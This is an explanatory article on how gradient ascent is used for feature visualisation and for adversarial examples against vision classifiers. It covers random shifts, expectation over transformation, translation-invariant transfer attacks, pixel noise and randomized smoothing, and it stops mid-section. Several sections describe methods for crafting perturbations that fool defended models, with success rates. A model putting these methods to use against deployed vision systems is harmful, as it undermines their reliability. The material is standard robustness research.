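# Random shifts, pixel noise, several resolutions and several models in feature visualisation and adversarial search

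## Searching for an image by gradient ascent, and why it produces noise

Feature visualisation and adversarial search both change the pixels of an image, step by step, until a trained vision model responds to it in a chosen way. Feature visualisation does this to show what some part of the model responds to, such as the output for "ladybug" in a photo classifier. Adversarial search does it to find an adversarial example, an input changed, usually by less than a person would notice, so that the model misclassifies it. In its plain form, the technique tends to produce something like television static, or a pattern that works on one model but fails on another. To counter this, researchers commonly shift the image at random, add noise to its pixels, build it from several resolutions, or search against several models at once.

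### One procedure, two uses

Training a neural network adjusts its weights to suit a collection of images. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

1. Choose a score s(x), a single number that the model computes from the image x and that ought to go up.
2. Compute the gradient ∇s(x) by backpropagation. It holds one number per pixel value: how fast the score would rise if that value rose.
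3. Take a small step along it, x ← x + η∇s(x), where η is the step size.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising or the steps run out.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named this method activation maximisation. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. Each run began with random pixel values, and after every step they rescaled the image so that its norm (its length as a vector) matched the average for the training data. Without some such limit, increasing the contrast can raise an activation indefinitely.

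Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier with 1,000 classes of photographs. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and maximised S_c(x) − λ‖x‖², where S_c is the score of class c and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The pictures were understandable, though each tended to mix several aspects of a class.

Adversarial examples date from the same year. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they used a standard gradient-based optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the model's loss for the wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried. The photo classifier AlexNet labelled every picture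 in one set "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

The starting image alone often determines which kind of image gradient ascent produces. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), unconstrained ascent from a random image tends to produce a "fooling" image, which looks like nothing recognisable but strongly activates the unit, while ascent from a real photograph easily produces an adversarial example.

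Most later work on adversarial examples limits the size of the change and maximises its effect, instead of looking for the smallest change that works. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the usual form, which is to maximise the loss L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ in an allowed set called the perturbation budget, where f is the model and y is the correct label. A common budget lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range, which is a bound on the L-infinity norm of δ.

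Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, run searches for both feature visualisations and adversarial examples. For feature visualisation, they take 1,000 steps without limiting how far the image can change. For adversarial examples, they start from a photograph, raise the score of a wrong class for 30 steps, and after each step clip every pixel value to within ε of the original. They also penalise changes that differ abruptly between neighbouring pixels. An ε of 0.01 was enough to make ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, classify a ladybug as a monarch butterfly. ViT, a transformer that processes the image as a grid of patches, needed 0.05. The demonstration covers three photographs, so these values are illustrations and don't measure how robust either model is.

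### What to maximise

The score can come from nearly any part of a model. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists most of the usual choices. A later addition is similarity in CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI that map images and captions to vectors in a shared space.

| Target | Score |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Activation of one unit at one position in the image |
| Channel | Activations of one filter across all positions |
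| Layer | Squared activations of a whole layer (the "DeepDream" objective) |
| Class logit | The model's raw output S_c for class c |
| Class probability | P_c, the share of class c after the softmax function has turned all logits into probabilities |
| CLIP similarity | Cosine of the angle between the image's vector and a target vector, from a caption or another image |

The choice between logit and probability looks like a detail, but it changes the picture. Since P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j), the gradient of its logarithm is

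∇log P_c = (1 − P_c)∇S_c − Σ_{j≠c} P_j∇S_j

Because of the sum at the end, the search can raise its score by pushing rival classes down, which need not add anything ladybug-like to the image. Simonyan and colleagues used logits for this reason, and their images looked worse when they used probabilities. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits but were less sure why. They suggested that the softmax may just be harder to optimise through. Nguyen and colleagues made a case for the softmax. Hartebeests and impalas are antelopes that look alike, so maximising the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the "impala" logit too, and the image may then show little that is specific to hartebeests.

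### Where the noise comes from

Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and followed the gradient for "bell pepper" in a version of AlexNet, without any precautions against noise. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, although it looks like coloured static to a person. Olah and colleagues had the same problem with another classifier, and carefully tuning the step size did not fix it. Long runs bring out some of what the unit detects, but fine-grained patterns dominate the image.

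Part of the noise comes from how convolutional networks shrink an image. A convolution slides a small filter across its input, and with a stride of 2 the filter moves two pixels at a time. In one dimension, a filter three pixels wide covers pixels 0, 1 and 2, then 2, 3 and 4, then 4, 5 and 6. Away from the edges, each even-numbered pixel falls under two filter positions and each odd-numbered pixel under one. The backward pass sends gradient along the same connections, so even pixels receive two contributions and odd pixels one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) shows that in two dimensions the imbalance multiplies to four to one. This creates a checkerboard in the gradient that is unrelated to the picture's content. A search that adds this gradient to the same pixels hundreds of times can build the checkerboard into the image.

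Max-pooling, another way of shrinking the image, keeps only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, it passes the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value and zero to the others. Odena and colleagues attribute the less regular noise that appears alongside the checkerboards to max-pooling.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Saliency Strikes Back* by splitting the gradient at each layer of two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, into coarse and fine components (low and high spatial frequencies). The share of high frequencies jumped at every max-pooling step. Untrained networks showed much the same jumps, which suggests that they come from the architecture rather than from anything the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window, reduced the high frequencies.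 So did using a stride of 1 in VGG16, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

They also found that a gradient without its high frequencies still predicts the model's output nearly as well near a given image, and they conclude that the fine-grained part is uninformative. That may be right for explaining a classification, which was their purpose, but it is too strong for a search, because the high frequencies also raise the score. To first order, a step η∇s raises the score s by η‖∇s‖², which is a sum over all frequencies, including the high ones.

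Architecture cannot fully explain the noise either. ViT has no max-pooling, and filtering its gradients helped Muzellec and colleagues less, but plain pixel ascent produces noise on vision transformers too, as Fort and Whitaker (2025) showed with CLIP models in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*.

They explain this by counting. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, while its CLIP vector has 512. Fixing all 512 still leaves roughly 150,000 directions in which the image can change without changing its vector. A great many images therefore match any one caption equally well. Some look like photographs, but far more look like nothing recognisable, and no term in the score gives the photographs a higher value.

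Counting explains why noise-like solutions exist, and a linear model helps explain why the search finds them so readily. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, Σ w_i x_i. If each pixel value may move by up to ε, the score rises most when every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds ε Σ|w_i|. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is 8/255, each pixel value adds about 0.0003 to the score on average, and all 150,528 together add about 47. The most efficient change is therefore faint and spread over the whole image, with signs that follow the weights rather than the outline of any object.

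The pattern looks like random noise, but it affects the model much more. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable to people, and the model still classified 51% of them correctly. The changes their search found were only about 0.06 in size and reduced accuracy to zero.

### Changing the objective or changing the path

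One formula covers the plain search and most of the remedies. Maximise over x:

J(x) = mean over m, t and n of s_m(t(x) + n)

- **t** is a random transformation of the image. When it is a horizontal and vertical shift, drawn afresh at each step, the trick is jitter. Averaging over many random draws of the transformations goes by the name of expectation over transformation, or EoT.
- **n** is pixel noise: random values added to the copy of the image that the model receives, and not kept in the image.
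- **m** runs over the models in the search. When the real goal is to fool some other model, those in the search are surrogate models, and success on the other model is transfer.

The plain search is the special case with one model, no transformation and no noise. Averaging over every possible draw is impossible, but the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, so each step can use a few random draws and its gradient will still be correct on average. Fort and Whitaker do this by adding up gradients over several CLIP models and several altered copies of the image. An adversarial search maximises the same J and clips the image to its budget as before.

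The multi-resolution parameterisation is a remedy that writes the image x as a sum of components at different resolutions and optimises them all together. It does not change J, and the formula has no symbol for it.

Suppose image A is a noise pattern that scores 30 in place and 5 after a shift of a few pixels, while image B shows a recognisable bell pepper and scores 25 in place and 24 when shifted. The plain objective ranks A above B, but an objective that averages over shifts ranks B well above A. Pixel noise and extra models can reverse a ranking in the same way, by lowering the average of any image whose score depends on exact pixel values or on the quirks of one network.

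Rewriting the image in different variables changes the direction of each step but not the score of any image, so A still scores 30 and B still scores 25. For example, a two-pixel image can be written as x₁ = a + b₁ and x₂ = a + b₂, where a is a coarse component shared by both pixels and b₁ and b₂ are fine ones. If the gradient is +1 for both pixels, a step of size 1 raises a by 2 and each b by 1, so both pixels brighten by 3. If the gradient is +1 for one pixel and −1 for the other, a two-pixel checkerboard, the two contributions to a cancel and the pixels change by +1 and −1. The coarse pattern therefore changes three times as fast as the fine one, but every two-pixel image can still be reached.

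This is a form of preconditioning, which rescales the directions of the gradient step without changing the objective. Olah and colleagues use another form, the Fourier version. In their words, preconditioning "does not change what the minimums are", but it can change which one the search reaches. This matters because a search on a real network stops after some hundreds or thousands of steps, at a good image that is rarely the best possible.

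The argument holds only as long as the new parameters can still produce every image. Some feature visualisation methods instead search the inputs of a generator network trained to produce realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this restricts the search to images the generator can produce, which excludes much of the noise.

### Smooth, rugged and flat

A popular explanation of the remedies is that they smooth a rugged loss surface. The loss surface is the loss as a function of the input image, with the model's weights fixed. If we flip the surface so that height represents the score, each location is an image and the search moves uphill.

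Smoothness is how slowly the gradient changes as the input moves. On a smooth surface the gradient still points in much the same direction after several steps, whereas on a rugged one it changes direction every step or two, and the search soon gets stuck at a small local maximum. Formally, a surface s is smooth when ‖∇s(x) − ∇s(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all pairs of images x and y, with a small constant L.

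Early evidence suggests that these problems can arise without a rugged landscape. Erhan and colleagues ran each of their searches from nine random starts and were surprised that most runs reached roughly the same pattern, as if the landscape had one main peak. Their networks were tiny by later standards. Linear classifiers provide stronger evidence, because their logits have the same gradient everywhere and so are perfectly smooth. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that these classifiers have adversarial examples too. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, the most weakly regularised linear classifier failed after an average distortion of 0.062, and a network with two hidden layers failed after 0.058.

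A flat maximum is a solution around which the objective stays high, whereas around a sharp maximum it falls quickly in every direction. Flatness differs from smoothness because it describes the objective near one point rather than over the whole surface. A rugged surface can therefore contain a flat maximum, and finding it doesn't make the rest of the surface smoother.

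## Shifting the image at random

Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka introduced jitter, the random shift of the image before each gradient step, in a 2015 Google blog post on "inceptionism". In feature visualisation, jitter mainly serves to reduce noise. In adversarial search, averaging over shifts can also help an image keep fooling the model after it is shifted, or fool other models.

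### The procedure

One way to shift an image without leaving a gap at the edge is to keep a canvas somewhat larger than the model's input:

1. Draw a random horizontal offset and a random vertical one.
2. Cut a crop of the model's input size out of the canvas at that position.
3. Run the model on the crop and compute the gradient of the score for the crop's pixels.
4. Add the gradient, times the step size, to the canvas pixels that the crop came from.
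5. Repeat with new offsets.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used a canvas of 272 by 272 pixels for a network that takes 227 by 227. The horizontal and vertical offsets can each be anything from 0 to 45 pixels, which gives 2,116 possible crops. The middle 182 by 182 pixels lie in every crop, but a corner pixel lies in only one, so the margins of the canvas change more slowly than the middle.

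Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, wrote jitter as an optimisation problem. Minimise over x:

R(x) + C · E_τ[ℓ(Φ(jitter(x; τ)), Φ₀)]

Φ is the part of the network under study, and Φ₀ selects the unit to maximise. The loss ℓ is the negative of that unit's activation, up to a scaling constant, so a lower loss means a stronger response. R penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and C sets the balance between the two terms. jitter(x; τ) is the crop whose pixel in row v and column u is x(v + τ₂, u + τ₁). E_τ is the average over the offsets τ₁ and τ₂, each drawn uniformly from 0, 1, …, T − 1.

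Apart from the penalty and the change of sign, this objective is J from the previous section with one model, no pixel noise and a shift for t. At each of their 300 steps, Mahendran and Vedaldi draw one pair of offsets and follow the gradient for that crop alone.

*Feature Visualization* combines shifts with other small transformations. At every step, its authors did the following in this order:

- pad the image by 16 pixels on each side
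- shift it by up to 16 pixels
- rescale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
- rotate it by a whole number of degrees, at most 5 either way
- shift it again by up to 8 pixels
- crop off the padding.

They ran Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. They also preconditioned the search. Because they used all of this together, we can't tell from the finished pictures how much the shifts alone contributed.

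### Why shifting removes some noise and spares the picture

Write g(x) for the gradient ∇s(x). If the model receives a shifted copy of x, the chain rule gives

gradient for x = shift(g(shift(x, τ)), −τ)

The model's gradient is computed with respect to the shifted copy, so it has to be shifted back by the same distance before it is used to update the original image. Step 4 of the procedure does this by mapping the gradient back to the pixels that the crop came from.

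We can treat the gradient as having two parts. One part stays at fixed positions in the model's input, whatever image lies there, like the checkerboard from strided convolutions. The other part moves with the image. For example, if a darker outline would make a bell pepper score higher, the gradient follows that outline wherever it goes. Shifting the gradient back lines up the copies of this second part, so averaging leaves it intact. But it moves the fixed part to a different place each time, so averaging blurs that part.

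For example, the three-pixel filter with a stride of 2 from the previous section gave even pixels two contributions to the gradient and odd pixels one. With shifts of −1, 0 and 1, the average at an even pixel is (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.33 and at an odd pixel (2 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.67. The average over all pixels is still 1.5, but the gap between neighbours has shrunk from 1 to 1/3, and odd pixels now have the larger value.

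Averaging over these three shifts multiplies the amplitude of a wave fixed to the pixel grid, with a wavelength of λ pixels, by (1 + 2cos(2π/λ))/3. For an alternating pattern, λ is 2 and the factor is −1/3. For a wavelength of 32 pixels, the factor is about 0.99. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical factors multiply, so a one-pixel checkerboard keeps 1/9 of its amplitude.

A wider range of shifts reaches longer waves. Averaging over T consecutive shifts leaves a fraction |sin(πT/λ) / (T sin(π/λ))|, which gives:

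| Length of the grid-fixed wave | Size left after shifts −1, 0, 1 | Size left after shifts 0 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0.33 | 0 |
| 8 pixels | 0.80 | 0 |
| 16 pixels | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 32 pixels | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The second column matches what Mahendran and Vedaldi used for the last layer of AlexNet. They set T to a quarter of the layer's stride, which is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring units of that layer. AlexNet's first convolution has a stride of 4, and later pooling raises the total to 8, 16 and then 32, so T is 8 for the last layer. Those eight shifts exactly cancel any unevenness that repeats every 4 or 8 pixels, but they have much less effect on patterns from the later pooling layers, which repeat every 16 or 32.

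The cancelling happens as steps add up in the canvas, since each step uses only one shift and blurs nothing by itself. If every step adds an alternating pattern of size 1, the pattern reaches size 300 after 300 steps without jitter. With shifts drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1, it ends up near 100, give or take about 16.

The two parts are harder to separate in a real network. Max-pooling windows, for instance, have fixed positions, but which position in a window receives the gradient depends on the pixel pattern. When the image moves by one pixel, the windows group its features differently, so the maximum in some windows comes from a different feature. Averaging then spreads the gradient over several positions, which should reduce this noise but not remove it.

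Jitter also preserves some noise. If a network responds to a fine texture equally well wherever it lies, the gradient for that texture survives the averaging, just as the outline of a bell pepper does. The main difference between jitter and blurring the image at each step is that a blur removes fine patterns of every kind, including the edges of objects, while jitter keeps the edges and any noise that still scores well after a shift.

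Mahendran and Vedaldi give a similar explanation, that jitter counteracts the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers by interpolating between pixels in the backward pass. Their evidence is a pair of pictures for AlexNet's "tree frog" unit, in which the one made with jitter has larger and crisper structures.

Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that penalising total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels, gave pictures just as good without jitter as with it. In their implementation, they ran 100 iterations of a separate procedure after every gradient step to smooth the image while preserving edges. This may have left little grid noise for jitter to remove, which could explain part of the disagreement. Both comparisons were made by eye, so they don't show how much jitter adds once some other smoothing is in place.

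### From shifts to expectation over transformation

Adversarial examples from the plain search often stop fooling the model after a small change in angle or position. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made such changes part of the search and named the method expectation over transformation. They maximise

E_t[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

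where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and y the wrong class that the search is aiming for. LAB converts an image to a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. The penalty compares the two images after the transformation, as the model receives them. As with jitter, which came two years earlier, each step draws new transformations.

For flat images, Athalye and colleagues drew from a range of transformations: scaling by 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, small changes in brightness, random noise and any shift that kept the image in the frame. They took 1,000 photographs, assigned each a random wrong class as its target and tested each resulting image under 1,000 fresh transformations. On average, the classifier Inception v3 chose the intended wrong class 96.4% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original photographs.

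The method also works when t is the rendering of a three-dimensional object and x is the object's surface pattern. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern, and the classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. Without the pattern, the classifier recognised the printed turtle every time.

Athalye and colleagues report that an adversarial example generally needs a larger change to the image if it has to survive rotation, shifts and rescaling than if it only has to survive rotation by up to 30 degrees. A search with a fixed perturbation budget can therefore fail just because the transformations are too varied. In the extreme case, if a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no change to the original image can affect the result.

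### Replacing the average with one convolution

An adversarial example can also fail when the model changes instead of the image. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, used shifts to improve transfer to models with defences. They start from a weighted sum of losses over all shifts of up to k pixels in each direction:

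maximise Σ w_ij L(f(shift(x, (i, j))), y)

where y is now the correct label. Computing this directly takes (2k + 1)² gradients per step, or 441 for k = 10. To avoid that, Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is almost the same as the gradient at the original:

g(shift(x, τ)) ≈ g(x)

Each term in the sum is then the original gradient, shifted back by a different distance. Adding up shifted copies of one array with fixed weights is a convolution, so the sum becomes W ∗ g(x), where the kernel W holds the weights. Computing it takes one backward pass and one fast convolution instead of hundreds of backward passes.

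Dong and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that convolutional networks tend to recognise an object wherever it lies. To check it, they shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels in each direction and found that the average loss of four networks varied smoothly with the shift. This is weak support because an average over 1,000 images can hide jumps in individual ones, and because the assumption concerns gradients rather than losses.

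This matters because a loss that doesn't change with shifts implies a different rule for the gradient. If L(shift(x, τ)) = L(x) for every image, then differentiating both sides gives

g(shift(x, τ)) = shift(g(x), τ)

If a network is perfectly shift-invariant, its whole gradient moves with the image. Shifting the gradient back then returns g(x) exactly, so averaging over shifts gives the plain gradient with no blur. The convolution shortcut instead treats the whole gradient as fixed to the grid. Real networks lie between these two cases, so the convolution blurs some edges and textures that real jitter would leave alone.

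The shortcut is therefore better understood as preconditioning. Before each step, it weakens the fine-grained components of the unshifted loss's gradient. Although the derivation starts by changing the objective, as jitter does, the resulting algorithm mostly changes the path the optimiser takes.

It still improved transfer considerably. Dong and colleagues used a 15 by 15 kernel with Gaussian weights, allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255, and tested the resulting images on eight defended models. The table shows average success rates over the eight models, calculated from their results.

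| Attack | Without the convolution | With the convolution |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one surrogate model | 12% | 25% |
| Ten steps with momentum, one surrogate | 14% | 30% |
| Ten steps with random resizing and padding, one surrogate | 20% | 41% |
| The same, four surrogates together | 62% | 82% |

The surrogate in the first three rows is Inception v3. Success rose with kernel size up to about 15 by 15, then levelled off. Kernels that gave less weight to larger shifts beat a uniform kernel in nearly every comparison, possibly because uniform weights can reverse the sign of some fine patterns, like the factor of −1/3 above, and so push the image the wrong way along them.

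The benefit was less consistent against models without defences, for which Dong and colleagues used a smaller 7 by 7 kernel. With random resizing and Inception v3 as the surrogate, success rose by less than two percentage points on three similar networks and by 10 to 12 points on two others. With a ResNet as the surrogate, success on one target fell from 78% to 74%. The one-step attack also became slightly worse at fooling the surrogate itself, as expected when the step no longer follows the steepest direction.

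The type of budget also mattered. When Dong and colleagues limited the overall length of the change (its L2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel value, the one-step attack on four surrogates improved only from about 21% to 22%, though the strongest attack still gained about 12 points. All the models in these tests are convolutional networks, and the defences date from 2018 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about vision transformers or newer defences.

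Dong and colleagues think the method helps because defended models rely on different image regions from ordinary models, and a blurred perturbation depends less on the exact regions the surrogate uses. The larger gains against defended models fit this explanation. But the blur also makes the perturbation coarser, and their experiments don't separate the two effects.

### How far to shift

Published settings for feature visualisation differ widely. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) used the transformations from *Feature Visualization* but varied the size of the shifts by layer. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) had also altered the transformations.

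| Source | Range of shifts |
|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | 0 to T − 1 pixels, with T a quarter of the layer's stride: 0 to 7 for AlexNet's last layer, none for its first |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0 to 45 pixels |
| *Feature Visualization* | Up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 |
| Longon (2025) | 0, 4 or 16 pixels depending on the layer, then half as much again in a second shift |

Random shifts don't remove regular patterns whose period is longer than the shift range, as the earlier table shows. A lattice that repeats every 16 or 32 pixels in the finished picture is a reason to try larger shifts.

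Even with larger shifts, of up to 45 pixels, Nguyen and colleagues got unnatural colours and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. They trace the repetition to the gradient, which strengthens the ostrich already in the picture while starting new ones elsewhere. Jitter is unlikely to suppress these extra heads, because they move with the image and still score well after a shift.

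One remedy for duplicate objects was to control where the crops fell. The procedure began with heavy smoothing, which tends to produce one blurry object, then enlarged the canvas in stages from 227 to 327 pixels while keeping the crops near its centre. It then sharpened only the middle of the picture for 30 steps and finished with 10 steps of ordinary jitter over the whole canvas. This gave far fewer duplicates, though it didn't guarantee a single object.

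Large shifts cause trouble when the target is one neuron at a fixed position. A unit in AlexNet's first layer responds to a patch of only 11 by 11 pixels, so a shift of 16 pixels moves the pattern entirely outside that patch. Smaller shifts still blur the feature that the search is meant to reveal. Before any nonlinearity, the unit's score is a weighted sum of the pixels in its patch, so the gradient is those weights, in the same place for every image. The weights are the feature, and jitter blurs them as it does any other pattern fixed to the pixel grid.

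Deeper units are more tolerant because they respond to larger patches of the image. In AlexNet, a unit's patch is 99 pixels wide by the third convolution and wider than the image by the last layer. Maximising a whole channel should also reduce the problem, since the score then sums the filter's responses at all positions, and a pattern that leaves one unit's patch enters another's.

Longon had to work with single neurons because the study compares how strongly the central neuron of a channel responds to different images. With large shifts, the finished image did not reliably activate that neuron strongly. Longon therefore used no jitter in the two earliest blocks of ResNet18 under study, 4 pixels in one layer of the next block and throughout the block after it, and 16 pixels everywhere else. The smaller shifts made some pictures harder to interpret, but Longon accepted this to get more accurate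 activation values.

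## Adding pixel noise

Pixel noise slightly changes an image's pixel values, whereas jitter moves the image around. At each step, the search computes the gradient at a noisy copy of the image and uses it to update the clean original. Methods that leave the noise in the image are different algorithms with a different purpose.

### Noise in the copy or in the image

The two update rules look much alike:

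- Input noise: x ← x + η∇s(x + n)
- Update noise: x ← x + η∇s(x) + n

In both, the search draws new noise n for each pixel value at every step from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

With input noise, the search climbs J(x) = E[s(x + n)], the general objective with one model and no transformation.

Update noise accumulates in the image from step to step. If nothing opposes it, noise of size σ per step grows to σ√T after T steps, so on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.01 reaches about 0.32 after 1,000 steps. The gradient has to keep pulling the image back towards a high score. The search is therefore a sampler rather than an optimiser, because it keeps moving among many images and spends more time near those that the objective favours.

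Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wrote such a sampler as

x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log P_c(x) + noise of standard deviation ε₃

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image and P_c(x) is the classifier's probability for class c. The first term makes the image more realistic and the second makes it more like the class. The noise moves the search between different images of that class. The rule approximates Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw random samples from a probability distribution, but omits the usual check that rejects some steps.

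In this scheme, plain activation maximisation has ε₁ = 0, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0. Its pictures are less varied because it has no noise term. Adding update noise alone would not make them recognisable. By Fort and Whitaker's counting argument, high-scoring images that look like noise far outnumber other high-scoring images, so a sampler with no p(x) term would mostly sample the noise-like ones.

The two kinds of noise are more closely related than they look. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, showed this for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training a network's weights with noisy gradients. Let y be the image after the gradient step but before the noise. The update-noise rule then becomes

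y ← y + n + η∇s(y + n)

The gradient now comes from a noisy copy of y, so on average y also climbs the smoothed objective. The difference is that the extra n stays in y and keeps it moving randomly. *Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients* (Vardhan and Stich, 2022) uses the input-noise rule for its analysis because the smoothing can then be varied separately from other randomness in the gradient.

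### What averaging does to the score

Written out, the averaged objective is

J(x) = ∫ s(x + n) φ(n) dn

where φ is the Gaussian density. Because φ is symmetric, this is the convolution of s with a Gaussian. The new score of an image is a weighted average of the old scores around it, with the nearest images counting most.

Convolution is linear, so we can split the score into a broad trend and a ripple and smooth each one separately, as Vardhan and Stich do. For a ripple cos(wx) in one dimension,

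E[cos(w(x + n))] = cos(wx) E[cos(wn)] − sin(wx) E[sin(wn)]

The second term is zero because n is as likely to be negative as positive. For a normal distribution, E[cos(wn)] = exp(−σ²w²/2), which leaves

E[cos(w(x + n))] = exp(−σ²w²/2) cos(wx)

The ripple keeps its position and wavelength, but its amplitude shrinks. Fast ripples shrink far more than slow ones. For an image with many pixels, w is a vector and w² becomes ‖w‖².

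This w measures how quickly the score rises and falls as the pixel values change, not how fine the patterns in the picture are. If the score is a plain weighted sum of pixel values, Σ a_i x_i, then averaging over noise changes nothing, since E[Σ a_i(x_i + n_i)] = Σ a_i x_i. The gradient is still the list of weights, including any checkerboard or static in it. Averaging over pixel noise can only remove the part of the gradient that differs from one noisy copy to the next.

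There is also a limit on how fast the smoothed gradient can change. Suppose the gradient of s is never longer than G. Then for any two images x and y,

‖∇J(x) − ∇J(y)‖ ≤ √(2/π) (G/σ) ‖x − y‖

When x moves in a direction u of length 1, ∇J changes at the rate E[∇s(x + n)(u·n)]/σ², which comes from differentiating the Gaussian instead of s. The gradient ∇s is at most G long, and |u·n| is σ√(2/π) on average, which gives the bound. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for σ = 1.

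*Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) gives a slightly looser bound, G/σ, for convex functions. The argument above also holds for neural network scores, which are generally not convex. *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) gives a bound for non-convex functions with an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of pixel values, because it uses the length of the whole noise vector, about σ√d, instead of the noise per pixel value.

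The bound can still be too loose to help. Networks built from convolutions, pooling and the usual piecewise linear units have a largest slope G, but G may be very large. Smoothing also changes the scores by up to Gσ√d. For σ = 0.05 and 150,528 pixel values, σ√d is about 19, while a budget of 8/255 allows a change of length at most about 12. Random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction, so the typical effect should be much smaller than the worst case.

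### A smooth average and a noisy estimate

A one-dimensional example shows both what the averaging achieves and what it costs. Take the loss

h(x) = x²/2 + 0.1 cos(50x)

which is a bowl with a small ripple. The ripple is only 0.1 high, but it dominates the gradient, x − 5 sin(50x), wherever x lies between −5 and 5. With σ = 0.05, σw is 2.5 and the ripple shrinks by a factor of exp(−3.125), or about 0.044. The bowl keeps its shape and only rises by a constant.

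| | Original loss | Averaged loss, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x − 5 sin(50x) | x − 0.22 sin(50x) |
| Fastest change in the ripple's gradient | 250 | 11 |
| Local minima | 80, out to almost 5 on either side | 4, all within 0.18 of zero |

The general bound only guarantees that the 250 falls to 80 or less, so here the smoothing does much better than the guarantee.

But a search has to estimate the averaged gradient from a few noisy copies. In one copy, the ripple contributes 5 sin(50(x + n)), which varies with a standard deviation of about 5/√2, or 3.5. Averaging N copies divides this by √N:

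| Draws per step | Sampling error in the gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 260 | 0.22 |

With 20 draws, the random error is nearly four times the ripple that remains in the averaged gradient. It takes about 260 draws to make the two equal. Doubling σ to 0.1 would remove almost all of the ripple, but 20 draws would still leave a random error of 0.8.

The expected surface is therefore smooth, but the gradient that the optimiser receives can still be very rough. The original ripple can trap the search in a local minimum because it is the same each time the search returns to a point, whereas sampling error changes at each step and tends to cancel over many small steps. If x barely moves over 13 steps with 20 draws each, the search benefits from nearly all 260 draws.

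This only works if the search draws new noise at each step. A search that reuses the same 20 noise patterns climbs or descends one fixed surface, the average of 20 shifted copies of the original. In the example, the gradient of that surface typically has a ripple of about 1.1, five times as large as in the true average, and that ripple can trap the search again.

There is some evidence that real classifiers have gradients like this. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give a single example in *SmoothGrad*. They moved a photograph along a straight line towards a copy with noise of 0.01, too little for a person to see. Inception v3 classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated strongly. Their aim was to show which pixels matter to a classification, so they averaged the gradients of noisy copies. They found little visible improvement beyond 50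 copies.

### Making images through a smoothed network

*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) used the averaged objective to turn photographs into images of other classes. It averaged a ResNet-50's output over noisy copies of the input, a defence against adversarial examples called randomized smoothing. If the averaged output for one class is far enough above the rest, no change to the input below a calculable L2 length can alter the classification.

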